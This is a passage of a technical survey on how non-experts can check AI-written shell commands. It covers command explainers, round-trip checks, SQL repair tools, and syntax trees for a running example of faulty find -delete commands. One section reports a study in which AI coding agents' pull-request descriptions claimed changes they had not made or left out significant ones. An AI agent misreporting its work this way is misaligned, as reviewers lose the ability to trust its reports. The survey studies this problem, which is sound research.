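where d is the description of the command and sᵢ is the catalogue's description of technique i. To choose a tactic, it averages the highest few similarities among the techniques that belong to each tactic and takes the tactic with the best average. On a test set that security experts had labelled, Raconteur found the right technique for 52.4% of commands and the right tactic for 75.0%. GPT-4 managed 26.0% and 55.5%.

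Keeping behaviour and purpose apart is sensible, because the command determines what it does but not why someone ran it. The purpose label is less reliable than the description it depends on, because mistakes in the description can carry over to it and because the formula picks the closest technique even when none fits. For command B, that might well be a technique for deleting files to hide an attack, which would make the explanation over-specified.

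Companies often have their own utilities that were not in a model's training data. Raconteur therefore searches the available documentation for passages related to the command and gives them to the describer. Deng and colleagues trained the search on the manual pages of 1,662 utilities. In a test, the search scored a related passage higher than an unrelated one about 98% of the time, while four general-purpose alternatives averaged about 86%.

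A company's utility may have the same name as a public one but do something different, and a model might rely on what it learned about the public one. To discourage this, the researchers replaced names in the training commands and documentation with random strings, so that the describer had to use the documentation. The same kind of search could help with command C, since GNU's notes on `-delete` include a warning against putting it first, but the describer would still have to apply that warning to the command.

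**Training data.** Raconteur's describer is ChatGLM2-6B, a small open model, further trained on questions and answers about shell commands. The full dataset has 254,000 examples, and 90% of them were used for training. The commands come from two public collections of attack commands, a set of generated remote-control attacks, NL2Bash, and a large library of shell scripts. GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote the answers with access to the documentation and to whatever the collections recorded about each command, such as its name, description and type of attack. The trained system does not receive those records.

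**Accuracy.** The researchers measured how much wording the explanations shared with reference answers. On one such measure, scored from 0 to 100, Raconteur got 53.1 for harmless commands and 58.8 for malicious ones, while GPT-4 got 36.2 and 30.5. But GPT-3.5-Turbo had written both the reference answers and the training answers, so Raconteur had learned to write in the style of the references. On 200 examples that four researchers had checked and refined, GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 45.9 and GPT-4 scored 36.9, which also suggests that style affected the results. *Bash-Commenter* reports an extreme case, in which GPT-4.1 scored 2.67% on a similar measure for single-line commands, while a simple program that reused comments from similar commands scored 9.40%.

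In a more informative test, the researchers gave each system's explanations to GPT-3.5-Turbo and asked it to decide whether the commands were malicious. It was right 81.8% of the time with Raconteur's explanations, 72.8% with GPT-3.5-Turbo's, 70.8% with GPT-4's, and 66.7% with those from ChatGLM2-6B without the extra training. Even with Raconteur's explanations, it missed about a fifth of the malicious commands.

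**User study.** The participants were 52 undergraduate and graduate students of computer science, who assessed their own skill with shell commands:

| Level | Experience | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|
| Elementary | 0–3 years | 35% |
| Intermediate | 3–7 years | 38% |
| Advanced | More than 7 years | 27% |

Participants first saw commands with explanations and rated, from 1 to 5, how well each explanation helped them understand the details, understand the intent, and decide whether the command was malicious. They then compared explanations with reference answers and rated their correctness. These two parts had 40 questions, half about malicious commands and half about harmless ones. In a third part, with 12 questions, they chose between two explanations and gave their reasons.

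Raconteur got the best ratings for malicious commands. For harmless commands, GPT-4 scored slightly higher on detail and correctness. The students generally preferred Raconteur's explanations, and mentioned their detail, clear layout and explicit warnings.

The students rated explanations but were not asked to approve or reject commands, so the study did not count wrong approvals or false rejections. The ratings also combine all participants, and even the least experienced were studying computer science. An analyst needs to know whether a command is an attack. "Deletes old log files" might be enough to decide that for command B, but a user who wanted to keep the logs in the subfolders would need to know more.

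Newer general models also seem to explain attacks fairly well. In *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (2026), average scores for explanations ranged from 3.79 to 4.64 out of 5 across four tasks. A language model scored the explanations, and the averages cover only attacks that the tested models had correctly identified.

### How often models misdescribe commands and code

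Westenfelder and colleagues argue that translating Bash into English is as hard as translating English into Bash. A model that writes commands can stick to familiar flags, but a model that describes commands has to handle whatever flags they contain. Describing should still be easier in one respect, because a command usually has a definite meaning, while a request can be ambiguous.

The most direct measurements come from the expert ratings in *Bash-Commenter*. Professionals with more than five years of Bash experience rated descriptions from 1 to 4 without knowing which system had written them. These are the shares that received a 1 or 2 for correctness:

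| Describer | What it described | Rated 1 or 2 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 100 multi-line scripts | 31% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | The same scripts | 34% |
| Bash-Commenter | The same scripts | 27% |
| Bash-Commenter | 200 single-line commands | 20.5% |

GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet date from early 2025, and much stronger models have since replaced them. The experts did not rate the two older models' descriptions of single-line commands, which are usually easier to explain. In a separate example, GPT-4.1 missed important details in a single-line command too, leaving out `-print0` and `-0`, the flags that protect file names containing spaces.

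Longer answers leave more room for false statements. *RubberDuckBench* (2026) tested models on 15 questions about code. On average, 58.3% of a model's answers contained invented details. OpenAI's o3, one of the best performers overall, had them in 10 of its 15 answers, and the lowest count for any model was 6. These models are now out of date, and a false detail does not always mislead the reader about what the code does.

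Khatib and colleagues made a small change to a program that altered its behaviour, asked a model to explain each version in plain English in a new conversation, and checked whether a person could identify the change by comparing the explanations. This method would suit shell commands well, and would show whether a describer's accounts correctly reflect how B differs from A or C.

On 150 changes to 50 short Python programs written by people, the results were:

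| Type of change | GPT-4 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Removing, repeating or moving a statement | 46% | 76% |
| Changing a comparison or calculation | 44% | 88% |
| Changing a value | 58% | 92% |
| All changes | 49.3% | 85.3% |

The failed explanations either were too general to mention the part that had changed or described what such a program normally does. For example, when the researchers removed a line that advanced a counter in a well-known sorting method, GPT-4 still described the counter as advancing. An explanation of Command C could easily make the same mistake, because `find` commands normally have `-delete` at the end.

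In more than 48% of the cases where GPT-5.2's explanation revealed the change, it also called the code wrong or warned that it would fail. An explanation like "this deletes everything, which is probably a mistake" helps a non-expert more than "this deletes everything" alone. But GPT-5.2 did worst on changes to statements, the type most like moving `-delete`, and missed 12 out of 50. One researcher did all the comparing for this part of the study. In a separate test, GPT-4's success rate fell from 76.5% for single functions to 17.3% for longer programs that do several things at once.

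A one-line command is shorter than any of these programs, and the best models of late 2026 are stronger than GPT-5.2, so those models probably describe ordinary one-line commands correctly more than nine times in ten. They are probably less reliable on commands that look ordinary but contain a small mistake, which is where users most need help.

Training can target such mistakes. *Bash-Commenter* makes small changes to commands, such as removing `-v` from `grep -v "a"`, which reverses which lines `grep` prints. Another model describes both versions, and the model being trained learns to prefer the description of the original command. Without this training, its score for shared wording on single-line commands fell from 33.4% to 23.0%, though this does not show how many factual errors the training prevented. The paper's five types of change include removing a flag (A to B) but not moving one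 (B to C).

AI agents also describe their own work. They usually submit changes to a software project as a pull request, a proposal with a written description for programmers to review. Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, found a clear mismatch between description and code in 1.7% of 23,247 pull requests. The rate varied from 0.4% for the agent Devin to 8.7% for GitHub Copilot.

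The real rate of misleading descriptions could be much higher. The researchers used a score that compared the length of the description with the amount of code changed, checked whether the types of file it mentioned had changed, and checked whether its wording suited the type of task. In a human-labelled sample, the score caught only 55% of the clear mismatches. A description that got one important detail wrong could easily pass. Another study, *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026), found that agents' descriptions were consistently close in meaning to their code. Pham and Ghaleb (2026), in *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment*, found that agents' messages about individual changes matched the code slightly better than people's did. The similarity scores used in these two studies can also miss a single wrong detail.

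Gong and colleagues also sorted 432 descriptions that were partly or wholly mismatched. The most common problem, found in 45.4% of them, was claiming changes that the agent had not made. Another 22.0% left out significant changes. Some of the false claims may come from pull requests that an agent opened before finishing the work, since the researchers advise reviewers to check that the request contains any changes at all. An agent that asks permission to run a command also describes something it has not yet done.

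## Checking the description against the request

A user who writes a request in English and gets back an English description of the command can compare the two, and refuse the command if they differ in a way that matters. The user in the running example asked to "delete the .log files in this folder that are more than 30 days old". An exact description of command B ends with "from this folder and all its subfolders", and one of command C begins with "deletes everything in this folder". Even without knowing Bash, the user can see that neither command matches the request.

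The comparison has to look both for parts of the request that are missing from the description and for parts of the description that the user didn't ask for. Command B does everything the user asked for, so only the second check catches the problem. *Text-to-SQL Domain Adaptation via Human-LLM Collaborative Data Annotation* (2025) describes a tool that helps people make this kind of comparison. Its users prepare pairs of English questions and queries in SQL, the standard language for databases. A language model links phrases in the question to steps in a plain-language explanation of the query, and the tool marks anything unmatched on either side in red. With command B, it would ideally mark "and all its subfolders".

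A program can also do the whole comparison. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) compares the request and the description clause by clause in both directions, for statements about what software must guarantee. *VeriTrans* (2026), which translates English into logical formulas, scores how many distinctive words the two share. The paper acknowledges that this score does not test whether the formula means the same as the request.

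### Round-trip correctness

Allamanis, Panthaplackel and Yin (2024), in *Unsupervised Evaluation of Code LLMs with Round-Trip Correctness*, turned the round trip into a score for language models. They start from code instead of a request. A model describes a piece of code, then writes new code from its own description. If the new code does the same job as the original, the description probably contained what mattered. For an original piece of code x, the score is

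RTC(x) = average of sim(x̂, x)

where x̂ is a new version written from a description of x, and sim is 1 if the new version passes the original's tests and 0 if it fails. The researchers drew three descriptions of each piece, at a setting that makes them vary, and wrote one new version from each. They limited descriptions to 128 characters. In an example from a Python library, one description missed a condition, one was right and one was simply wrong. Only the right one led to code that passed, so the score was 1/3.

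A model can sometimes guess the missing code from its surroundings without any description. To allow for this, the researchers also had each model work from the empty instruction "TODO: Implement." and subtracted that score. On a set of short Python problems, the best of seven models scored 40.2%, and 30.4 percentage points of that came from its descriptions. The weakest model's descriptions did not help.

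Across the seven models, the score correlated at 0.96 with the share of problems each model solved in the ordinary way. That makes it a good way to rank models, but not necessarily to judge a single output, because an average over many problems can be accurate even if many of the individual verdicts are wrong. The score also doesn't depend on the user's request. If a model correctly describes command C as deleting everything, and then writes another command that deletes everything, C gets full marks whatever the user asked for.

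Round-trip correctness is better suited to testing a describer before anyone relies on it. If the describer leaves the subfolders out of its description of B, a model working from that description would probably write something like A. Running both commands in a test folder with an old log in a subfolder would reveal the difference. Westenfelder and colleagues similarly compared pairs of Bash commands by running them and giving a language model the outputs along with the task. Allamanis and colleagues also point out that a model could get a perfect round-trip score by repeating the code as its "description", which would be useless to a non-expert.

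Later work adapts this idea. *Can LLMs Compress (and Decompress)?* (2026) tests whether models can exactly reverse an operation, without using descriptions. Asking the models to reflect on their mistakes did not make them consistent. *Round-Trip Mutation Testing* (2026) uses a deliberately general description so that the rewritten program often differs from the original. Programmers can then check whether their tests detect the difference. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (2026) translates English into a formal language, back into English, and into the formal language again. It then compares the two formal versions, but treats agreement as necessary rather than sufficient, since both can have the same wrong meaning.

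### How much a match is worth

Suppose that 10 of every 100 commands are wrong, and that 5% of the right ones get a description that wrongly seems not to match. How much a match is worth then depends on how many of the 10 wrong commands the descriptions expose:

| | 8 of 10 exposed | 3 of 10 exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Right commands that match | 85.5 | 85.5 |
| Wrong commands that match | 2 | 7 |
| Share of matching commands that are wrong | 2.3% | 7.6% |
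| Share of mismatching commands that are wrong | 64% | 40% |

In general,

share of matches that are wrong = w(1 − c) ÷ [w(1 − c) + (1 − w)(1 − f)]

where w is the share of commands that are wrong, c the share of those that the descriptions expose, and f the share of right commands with a false mismatch. Without any check, 10% of the commands would be wrong. The better describer removes more than three quarters of that risk and the worse one about a quarter, but the user sees the same thing in both cases, a description that matches.

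These figures hold only if the user notices every mismatch. If the descriptions expose eight wrong commands and the user notices only four, 6.6% of the commands they accept are wrong. False alarms also make up a larger share of mismatches as models improve. Suppose only 1 command in 100 is wrong, and the descriptions still expose 80% of wrong commands and raise false alarms on 5% of correct ones. Then just 0.2% of the commands whose descriptions match the request are wrong, but about six out of seven mismatches are false alarms.

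Descriptions might expose only 3 wrong commands in 10 if the describer makes the same errors as the model that wrote the commands. If the model misread the request as including subfolders, B carries out that misreading correctly, and a describer that has not seen the request will mention the subfolders. But if the model and the describer both misinterpret `-delete`, C's description will match the request. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Code via Semantic Triangulation* (2025) gives an example in which a program and a separately generated statement of what it should achieve, both based on the request, contain the same error. *Scaling Human-AI Coding Collaboration Requires a Governable Consensus Layer* (2026) accordingly treats agreement after a round trip as a sign of consistency and leaves correctness to independent checks.

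*claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest thing to real rates. Its dataset contains 3,234 pairs of an English requirement and a formal statement meant to express it, and 43% of the pairs did not agree. One model described the formal statement without access to the requirement, and another compared the two English texts. For statements in Dafny, a language for programs with machine-checked guarantees, this caught 94.5% of the faulty pairs and wrongly flagged 8.3% of the good ones. If the same rates applied to shell commands and 10 in 100 commands were wrong, only 0.7% of the commands judged to match their requests would be wrong. When the first model had access to the requirement, the share of faulty pairs caught was 6 to 9 percentage points lower across four formal languages.

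Results for shell commands would probably be worse than this. The faulty pairs were made by deliberately changing correct ones, for example by reversing a statement's meaning, and a model's own mistakes can be harder to spot. Amster and colleagues cite two less favourable results. Clover, an earlier system, accepted all 60 correct programs but rejected only 40–70% of each type of incorrect one on a single attempt. In Mathesis, which used mistakes that models had made, the round trip scored 0.65, compared with 0.85 for showing a model the request and the formal statement together, on a scale where 1 means no missed errors and no false alarms.

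In Amster and colleagues' tests, the advantage of the round trip nearly disappeared with the strongest judge, Gemini 3.7 Flash. A designer who wants an automatic check may therefore do just as well by giving a strong model the request and the command, but a non-expert checking the command still needs the description.

*Estimating Correctness Without Oracles in LLM-Based Code Generation* (Valentin, Madadi and colleagues, 2025) presents another automatic check, in which a model writes several programs for the same request and the programs' behavior is compared, without using descriptions. This identified about two-thirds of the incorrect programs with no reported false alarms, but it would miss a mistake that every version shares. With shell commands, a difference could also mean that the request has more than one reasonable meaning.

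### Vague requests

Command B is wrong only if "in this folder" has its ordinary meaning. The descriptions of A and B can both seem to match the request to users who meant everything under the folder or who never thought about subfolders.

Models often settle such questions without mentioning them. In *Text-to-SQL Models Make Choices Without Saying So*, Xu, Lin and Ma (2026) give the example of a request for the "average rental price per day" of some films. If one film costs $6 for two days and another $6 for six days, the average of the two daily prices is $2.00, but the average price divided by the average number of days is $1.50. The researchers ran 204 tests of this kind on four models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, with instructions to state their assumptions and provide queries for other interpretations. The models still mentioned the choice in only 38–70% of the tests.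 When they could compute both answers, they gave both only 15–58% of the time.

A description helps the user notice such a choice only if it mentions it. "From this folder and all its subfolders" does this for B. For A, "from this folder" just repeats the request, while "from this folder but not its subfolders" shows the user that there was a choice. A describer that has not seen the request has no basis for emphasizing this detail, and listing everything a command leaves alone would be tedious. One solution is to write the description without using the request and have a separate step look for choices the request left open.

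Xu and colleagues tested a similar step. Their system first checks whether a request has more than one interpretation, then answers each one. Compared with giving a single answer, this covered every interpretation for a larger share of ambiguous requests, an increase of 29 to 63 percentage points, without making answers to clear requests less precise. In simulated conversations, it also took 35 to 41 fewer user turns per 100 requests than asking a clarifying question. For the old logs, the system could show A and B together, with descriptions that differ only in the part about subfolders.

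People notice more when they can see the alternatives. In the *PleaSQLarify* (2026) study, several of the 12 participants said they had not realised their database request was ambiguous until the system displayed other interpretations. One wondered whether "lasting two hours" meant exactly two hours or at least two. Five participants found an interpretation they considered more useful than their original one. Such people partly work out what they want while choosing, so comparing a command with their original request cannot settle whether it is the right one.

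Alternatives can also be distracting. Virk and Liu (2025), in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, asked marketing and sales professionals to find flaws in AI-written data analyses from accurate descriptions of them. They offered a bonus for good performance and warned participants that the AI often made mistakes. In one task, the AI was asked to find the best price between $800 and $1,200 but tested only $1,000. Five of 10 participants caught this in ordinary prose, and eight of nine did when the description separated the steps clearly. When each step also came with two technical alternatives, only four of nine caught it. On half of the eight tasks, though, people who saw alternatives found the most flaws. Participants were generally worse at noticing what was missing than what was wrong, which is a reason to state plainly that A leaves the subfolders alone.

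A concrete case may be easier to judge than a description. *Choose, Don't Label* (2026) describes a system that finds a situation in which the candidate programs behave differently, groups the programs by result, and offers the user up to four answers in plain language. For A and B, the question could be "Should this also delete `archive/app.log`, an old log in a subfolder?" The system still has to generate the right candidates and ask the right question. *Articulating Assumptions in AI-Generated Scientific Analyses through Task Decomposition* (2026) tested several models on spotting ambiguities in scientific instructions, and its results suggest that recognising an important choice and asking a good question about it are separate skills.

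### Correcting a program through its description

Once a user has spotted a mismatch, the description can also help them fix it. *IntelliExplain* (Yan, LaToza and Yao, 2024) presents a system that hides the code, describes it, and asks the user what is wrong. The system revises the code and describes it again until the user is satisfied. For SQL, the description is a question that the query would answer. One request was for the number of left-handed winners who had played in a tennis championship. The system's restated question added "but their opponents were not left-handed", which showed that the query contained a condition missing from the request.

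Twenty undergraduates with little or no programming experience completed the IntelliExplain study. Half used IntelliExplain and half used ordinary GPT-3.5. Each person had 10 SQL and 10 Python problems, all chosen because GPT-3.5's first answer was wrong.

| | IntelliExplain | GPT-3.5 alone |
|---|---|---|
| SQL problems solved | 21.9% | 10.3% |
| Python problems solved | 51.7% | 26.4% |
| Average time per SQL problem | 90 seconds | 148 seconds |
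| Average time per Python problem | 153 seconds | 181 seconds |

The descriptions were accurate for all 20 problems, but only five of the SQL descriptions and seven of the Python ones showed the error in the code, since a short description can leave out the faulty part. Every first SQL query was wrong, but participants gave the system feedback on only 53% of the SQL problems. Two of the SQL questions were ambiguous, and most participants noticed nothing wrong in the descriptions for those questions. When participants told the system how to fix a query, the fix worked 36% of the time.

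To make descriptions easier to compare with the user's question, IntelliExplain gave the SQL describer the question and told it to use a similar style. This could also lead the describer to echo the question, which may have hidden some errors. The comparison between the groups is not entirely fair, because only the IntelliExplain group saw the results of running the code. Every first answer was wrong, so the study could not measure how often people reject a right one.

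*SQLucid* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a SQL query as a numbered list of steps that the user can edit. If someone asks about the first quarter of 2022 and a step reads "Keep the records where month is January", they can change "is January" to "is between January and March" and add a step for the year. The system then rewrites the corresponding parts of the query. Fixed grammar rules produce the steps from the query alone, so the description cannot copy the request. Users can also see the data that remains after each step.

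Thirty university students, half of whom had never used SQL, spent 10 minutes each with SQLucid and two earlier systems, working on eight tasks. Of the tasks they considered finished, 85% were correct with SQLucid, compared with 67% for a system that let them change parts of the query through menus and 56% for one that asked multiple-choice questions. SQLucid's first query was right only about half the time, so people corrected many mistakes. Those who had never used SQL got 5.4 tasks right on average, close to the experts' 5.9. In a second study with eight people, accuracy was 81.6% with the written steps alone and 84.3% with all of SQLucid's features, so most of the accuracy seems to come from the text. The extra features mainly helped people finish more tasks.

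Even with SQLucid, 15% of the answers that people accepted were wrong, although their average confidence was 6.4 out of 7. *Natural Language Interfaces for Databases* (2025) also reports an earlier comparison in which interactive repair tools of this type were no faster or more accurate than editing the SQL by hand, though some people cannot edit SQL.

*NaturalEdit* (Tang, Meininger and colleagues, 2025), a newer system for programmers, has the user approve a change to the description before the code changes. In a test, 20 experienced developers got 95.0% of the work right with it, compared with 81.7% with a simpler version that also had descriptions. When one developer asked for the "best" score, the revised description read "highest", which settled the meaning before the system wrote any code. Tang and colleagues warn that a readable description can make people feel more in control while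 still hiding errors.

### From database queries to deleting files

These studies tested whether people notice a phrase that does not belong, and that skill should carry over to shell commands. "And all its subfolders" is no harder to spot than "but their opponents were not left-handed". One-line commands are also about as short as many SQL queries. A program could describe common `find` commands with fixed rules, as SQLucid does for queries.

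The database tasks, however, only looked up data, so a person who accepted a wrong query got a wrong answer and could try again. A command that deletes files has to be corrected before it first runs. A system could still imitate SQLucid's intermediate results by listing the files that reach the deletion step instead of deleting them. For command C, that list would include everything in the folder.

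The Python results carry over less well to shell commands. IntelliExplain ran each program on test cases and told participants when it had failed, so they knew there was a mistake to find. Seven of the 10 participants looked at those results before reading the description. Someone who asks for a command to delete old logs usually hasn't written any tests, so they get no such warning.

Editing the steps would also need more care than in SQLucid, which can rearrange the steps within a simple query because their position in the list does not matter. In a `find` command, the order of the steps can change what the command does. If a user tried to fix C by adding "only files ending in `.log`" after the deletion step, and the system put the new condition there, the command would still delete everything. The system would have to work out where the condition belongs, then describe the whole new command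 from scratch so that the user could check it.

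## Syntax trees: showing how a command is put together

The other remedy Agarwal and colleagues suggested was to draw the command's abstract syntax tree. This tree is built by a parser, a program that works out how the parts of a line fit together. A conventional parser follows fixed rules, so it always produces the same tree for the same line, whatever the user requested. But a shell command must fit two sets of rules, the shell's and the utility's, and a tree based only on the shell's rules does not show what is wrong with command C.

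### From a line of text to a tree

Command C uses few of the shell's features, so here is a busier line:

`mkdir "logs-$(date +%F)" && find . -name '*.log' | sort > list.txt`

It creates a folder named after today's date and then, if that worked, saves a sorted list of log files in `list.txt`.

Bash first splits the line into tokens. *The Bourne-Again Shell*, a guide by Bash's maintainer, Ramey, lists three kinds: operators, reserved words such as `if` and `while`, and ordinary words. This line has three operators (`&&`, `|` and `>`) and eight words. The double quotes make `"logs-$(date +%F)"` a single word, even though it contains a space.

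Looking for spaces and quotation marks is not enough to find the words. The documentation of bashlex, a Python version of Bash's own parser, gives the example `cat <(echo "a $(echo b)") | tee`, where Python's standard splitter breaks the inner command in two. Context matters as well. Ramey offers this valid command, which prints the word "for":

`for for in for; do for=for; done; echo $for`

The first `for` starts a loop, the second names a variable, and the third is the value that the loop gives it.

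The parser then groups the tokens into larger units, including simple commands and lists. GNU's *Simple Commands* defines the first, and the Bash Reference Manual's *Lists of Commands* defines the second.

| Unit | What it consists of | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Simple command | A row of words, the first of which usually names a program | `find . -name '*.log'` |
| Redirection | An operator and a file name, attached to a command | `> list.txt` |
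| Pipeline | One command, or several joined by pipes | `find` and `sort` |
| List | One or more pipelines, joined by operators such as `&&` and `;` | The whole line |
| Substitution | A command inside a word, which Bash replaces with the command's output | `$(date +%F)` |

The result is this tree:

```
list, joined by &&
├── simple command
│   ├── mkdir
│   └── "logs-$(date +%F)"
│       └── substitution
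│           └── simple command
│               ├── date
│               └── +%F
└── pipeline
    ├── simple command
    │   ├── find
    │   ├── .
    │   ├── -name
    │   └── '*.log'
    └── simple command
        ├── sort
        └── redirection: > list.txt
```

Pipes bind more tightly than `&&`, so `find` and `sort` share a branch, and neither runs if `mkdir` fails. The redirection belongs to `sort`, so the file receives the sorted list.

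Grouping of this kind is hard to see in the text of a command. Consider `cd backup && rm *.log; rm *.tmp`, where `cd` moves to another folder. Someone reading from left to right might expect both deletions to happen in `backup`. But `;` binds more loosely than `&&`:

```
list, joined by ;
├── list, joined by &&
│   ├── cd backup
│   └── rm *.log
└── rm *.tmp
```

If there is no `backup` folder, `cd` fails and Bash skips the first `rm`, but it still runs the second in whatever folder the user was already in. The tree puts the second `rm` on its own branch, so the reader may notice that it runs even if `cd` fails.

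### Full trees, abstract trees and trees inside models

A full parse tree has a node for every grammar rule that the parser applied. In the grammar of POSIX, the standard for Unix-like systems, even the one-word command `ls` is a simple command inside a command inside a pipeline inside a list. An abstract syntax tree, like those above, leaves out nodes that don't affect the command's meaning, such as a pipeline with only one member.

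Which details count as unimportant depends partly on the tree's designer. With the software described in libbash's *A Python library for parsing Bash scripts into an AST*, turning a tree into text and parsing it again occasionally adds a grouping node, which changes the tree but not what the script does. Quotation marks matter more to someone checking a command. If a tree records `'*.log'` as plain `*.log`, it looks the same as the tree for the unquoted version, which can behave differently from one folder to the next. bashlex records where each node begins and ends in the line, so a display can point back to the original text, quotation marks included.

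Many syntax trees are never shown to users. Bharadwaj and Shevade's translation model generates a tree as a step towards producing a command, but it displays a grid of matching phrases instead. Magnum, the winning team in the NLC2CMD competition, parsed commands into trees to replace file names, numbers and other arguments with general labels, which cut the vocabulary from 7,070 words to 719. A smaller vocabulary makes learning easier, but the labels remove details that a user needs to check. With labels, `-mtime +30` and `-mtime -30` would presumably look the same, although the first selects old logs and the second selects recent ones. Security software uses other trees as input. The uses listed for unbash, a parser with 8.7 million weekly downloads, include permission prompts and allowlists.

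### The shell's grammar and find's grammar

This is the shell's tree for command C:

```
simple command
├── find
├── .
├── -delete
├── -type
├── f
├── -name
├── '*.log'
├── -mtime
└── +30
```

The shell's grammar goes no deeper than this. Bash passes the words to `find`, which interprets them, so the tree does not connect `-type` with its value, `f`. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2018) encountered this limit when they built their translation systems. *NL2Bash* describes Bash's grammar as "shallow" and points out that command options have no syntax tree.

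Command B has the same nine words, with `-delete` at the end of the row. A careful reader could spot the difference, but the tree doesn't show that it matters. The tree for `ls -l -a` is also a row of words, but the order of its flags doesn't matter.

The other tree follows `find`'s own rules. `find` treats the words after the starting folder as an expression, with an unwritten "and" between neighbouring parts. It still works from left to right and, according to *find(1)*, abandons an "and" as soon as the left side is false. Under these rules, command C becomes:

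```
and
├── and
│   ├── and
│   │   ├── -delete
│   │   └── -type f
│   └── -name '*.log'
└── -mtime +30
```

And command B becomes:

```
and
├── and
│   ├── and
│   │   ├── -type f
│   │   └── -name '*.log'
│   └── -mtime +30
└── -delete
```

In B's tree, `find` reaches `-delete` only if everything on the branch above it is true. In C's tree, `-delete` comes first, so `find` deletes files before testing them. This error is visible in the expression tree but not in the shell's tree.

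It reveals the error only to someone who knows how `find` uses "and", though. In everyday English, "delete and is a file and ends in .log" sounds like a set of conditions that all apply at once, which is the misreading that makes C look safe in the first place. An indented outline would be clearer. For B:

```
For each item in this folder and its subfolders:
    if it is a regular file,
        and its name ends in .log,
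            and its contents last changed at least 31 days ago,
                delete it.
```

For C:

```
For each item in this folder and its subfolders:
    delete it.
    If that worked, check whether it was a regular file,
        then whether its name ended in .log,
            then whether its contents last changed at least 31 days ago.
                Do nothing with the answer.
```

These outlines are back-translations that keep the tree's structure. A program could generate them from the expression tree with fixed rules, so it would not switch to the usual English order, which puts the conditions first.

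Even someone who knows how `find` evaluates an expression can easily misapply the rule when explaining it in prose. De Smedt (2007) posted *find -delete .. Do What I Mean?* to the `find` mailing list after making the same mistake as in command C. Eric Blake had explained that `find` works through an expression until some part is false, and that a successful deletion counts as true. Blake then concluded that `find` moves on to the name test if the deletion fails, but by that rule it moves on if the deletion succeeds. Blake's error doesn't affect which files `find` deletes.

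Expression trees also help with grouping. Suppose a user wants to delete both `.log` and `.tmp` files and gets this command, in which `-o` means "or":

`find . -name '*.log' -o -name '*.tmp' -delete`

The unwritten "and" binds more tightly than `-o`, so the deletion applies only to the `.tmp` files:

```
or
├── -name '*.log'
└── and
    ├── -name '*.tmp'
    └── -delete
```

The fix is to put parentheses around the two name tests. But parentheses also have a meaning in the shell's grammar, so the user has to type `\(` and `\)`. The backslash stops the shell from interpreting the parenthesis, which `find` then uses to group the tests. A non-expert can't tell from looking at `\(` that the backslash is shell syntax and the parenthesis is `find` syntax.

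Some commands take other commands or programs as arguments. In `find . -name '*.log' -exec rm {} \;`, the flag `-exec` makes `find` run `rm` on each matching file. The shell parses `rm` as an ordinary argument to `find`, so a tool that used the shell's tree to list the programs in this line would miss the one that deletes files. Other utilities, such as `awk`, take programs written in their own language. Lin and colleagues left those commands out of their data.

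`find` can print its own expression tree with the option `-D tree`, but findutils' *Debug Options* manual page warns that most people will not find this kind of output helpful. It is also a dangerous way to check a command, because `find` prints the tree and then runs the search. Adding `-D tree` to command C would display the mistake and delete everything anyway.

### Tools that use the structure

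The competition's organisers used a parser called bashlint to clean their data. They parsed each command into an abstract syntax tree, rebuilt the text from the tree, and kept the command only if the result matched the original exactly. This removed commands with broken syntax, unknown utilities or flags that the utility does not have. bashlint therefore needs information beyond the shell's grammar, such as which flags belong to `find`. Command C should still pass, because every flag in it is a real `find` flag with an allowed value. The organisers' score ignored the order of flags, which they illustrated with two `find` commands that differed only in that order, though in that case the order made no difference to what the commands did.

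A website called explainshell pairs each piece of a command with the passage about it in the manual. Its author, Idan Kamara, wrote bashlex for this purpose. The site extracts the descriptions of options from manual pages in advance. When someone enters a command, the site looks up the text for each node in the command's tree and draws lines between the command and the text. Linux Magazine's *Explainshell* compares this to how school English classes parse sentences. Kamara, quoted in makandra cards' *Ever wanted man pages that actually help?*, says the site covers 29,761 manual pages and has "errors here and there", especially where a page has an unusual layout. An earlier version sorted the paragraphs of each page into those that described options and those that did not, while the current one reads the page's formatting codes or uses a language model.

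This pairing is useful for command C. The manual's warning against putting `-delete` first is in the entry for that flag. De Smedt missed the general rule about expressions because it was in a different part of the manual, and thought a hint next to `-delete` would have helped. explainshell should put the warning there. However, the same warning would appear for A and B, because it is attached to the flag wherever the flag appears. The user would still have to decide whether it applied, and a non-expert might well conclude that `-delete` does not come first in command C, because it is the third word on the line.

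ShellCheck users don't have to read a tree. The tool parses a script, searches the result for patterns that often cause trouble, and prints a warning for each one. *ShellVis* (Horowitz and Heer, 2026) describes it as popular. Some of its rules depend on the second grammar. For example, it warns about unquoted patterns after `-name`, a warning that makes sense only for utilities where `-name` takes a pattern.

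A simple rule would catch command C: when "and" joins all the parts of a `find` expression, any test with no action after it triggers a warning. C has three such tests, while A and B have none. Youngman objects that the files would still be gone, but this applies only if `find` prints the warning while running. A separate checker, or the AI system that suggested the command, could warn the user before they pressed Enter. Either would need `find`'s grammar to do this.

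No such rule can catch command B, because searching subfolders is normal and whether it is a mistake depends on the request. A user who takes a lack of warnings as approval would be no better protected against B than before.

### Grammars written by AI

Lin and colleagues counted more than 250 Bash utilities, and writing a grammar for each by hand would take a long time. In *The Command Line GUIde*, Kasibatla, Medleri Hiremath and colleagues (2025) had a language model write the grammars from manual pages. Their program, GUIDE, uses each grammar to build a panel of buttons and text boxes for the utility. Clicking a flag in the panel adds it to the command, and editing the command updates the panel. When the command changes, so does an AI-written summary of what it should do.

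Simply asking the model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for a grammar produced unusable results, even for simple utilities. The researchers therefore had it first write 20 sample commands from the manual page and list the flags in each. It then drafted a grammar, which had to parse every sample and identify every flag. Three AI agents repaired the draft in turn. The first fixed errors in the grammar's own syntax. The second looked for rules in the wrong order, since a parser that tries `--print` before `--print0` will stop too early and leave the `0` unparsed. The third worked on samples that still failed. If any samples failed after that, the process started again, up to five times.

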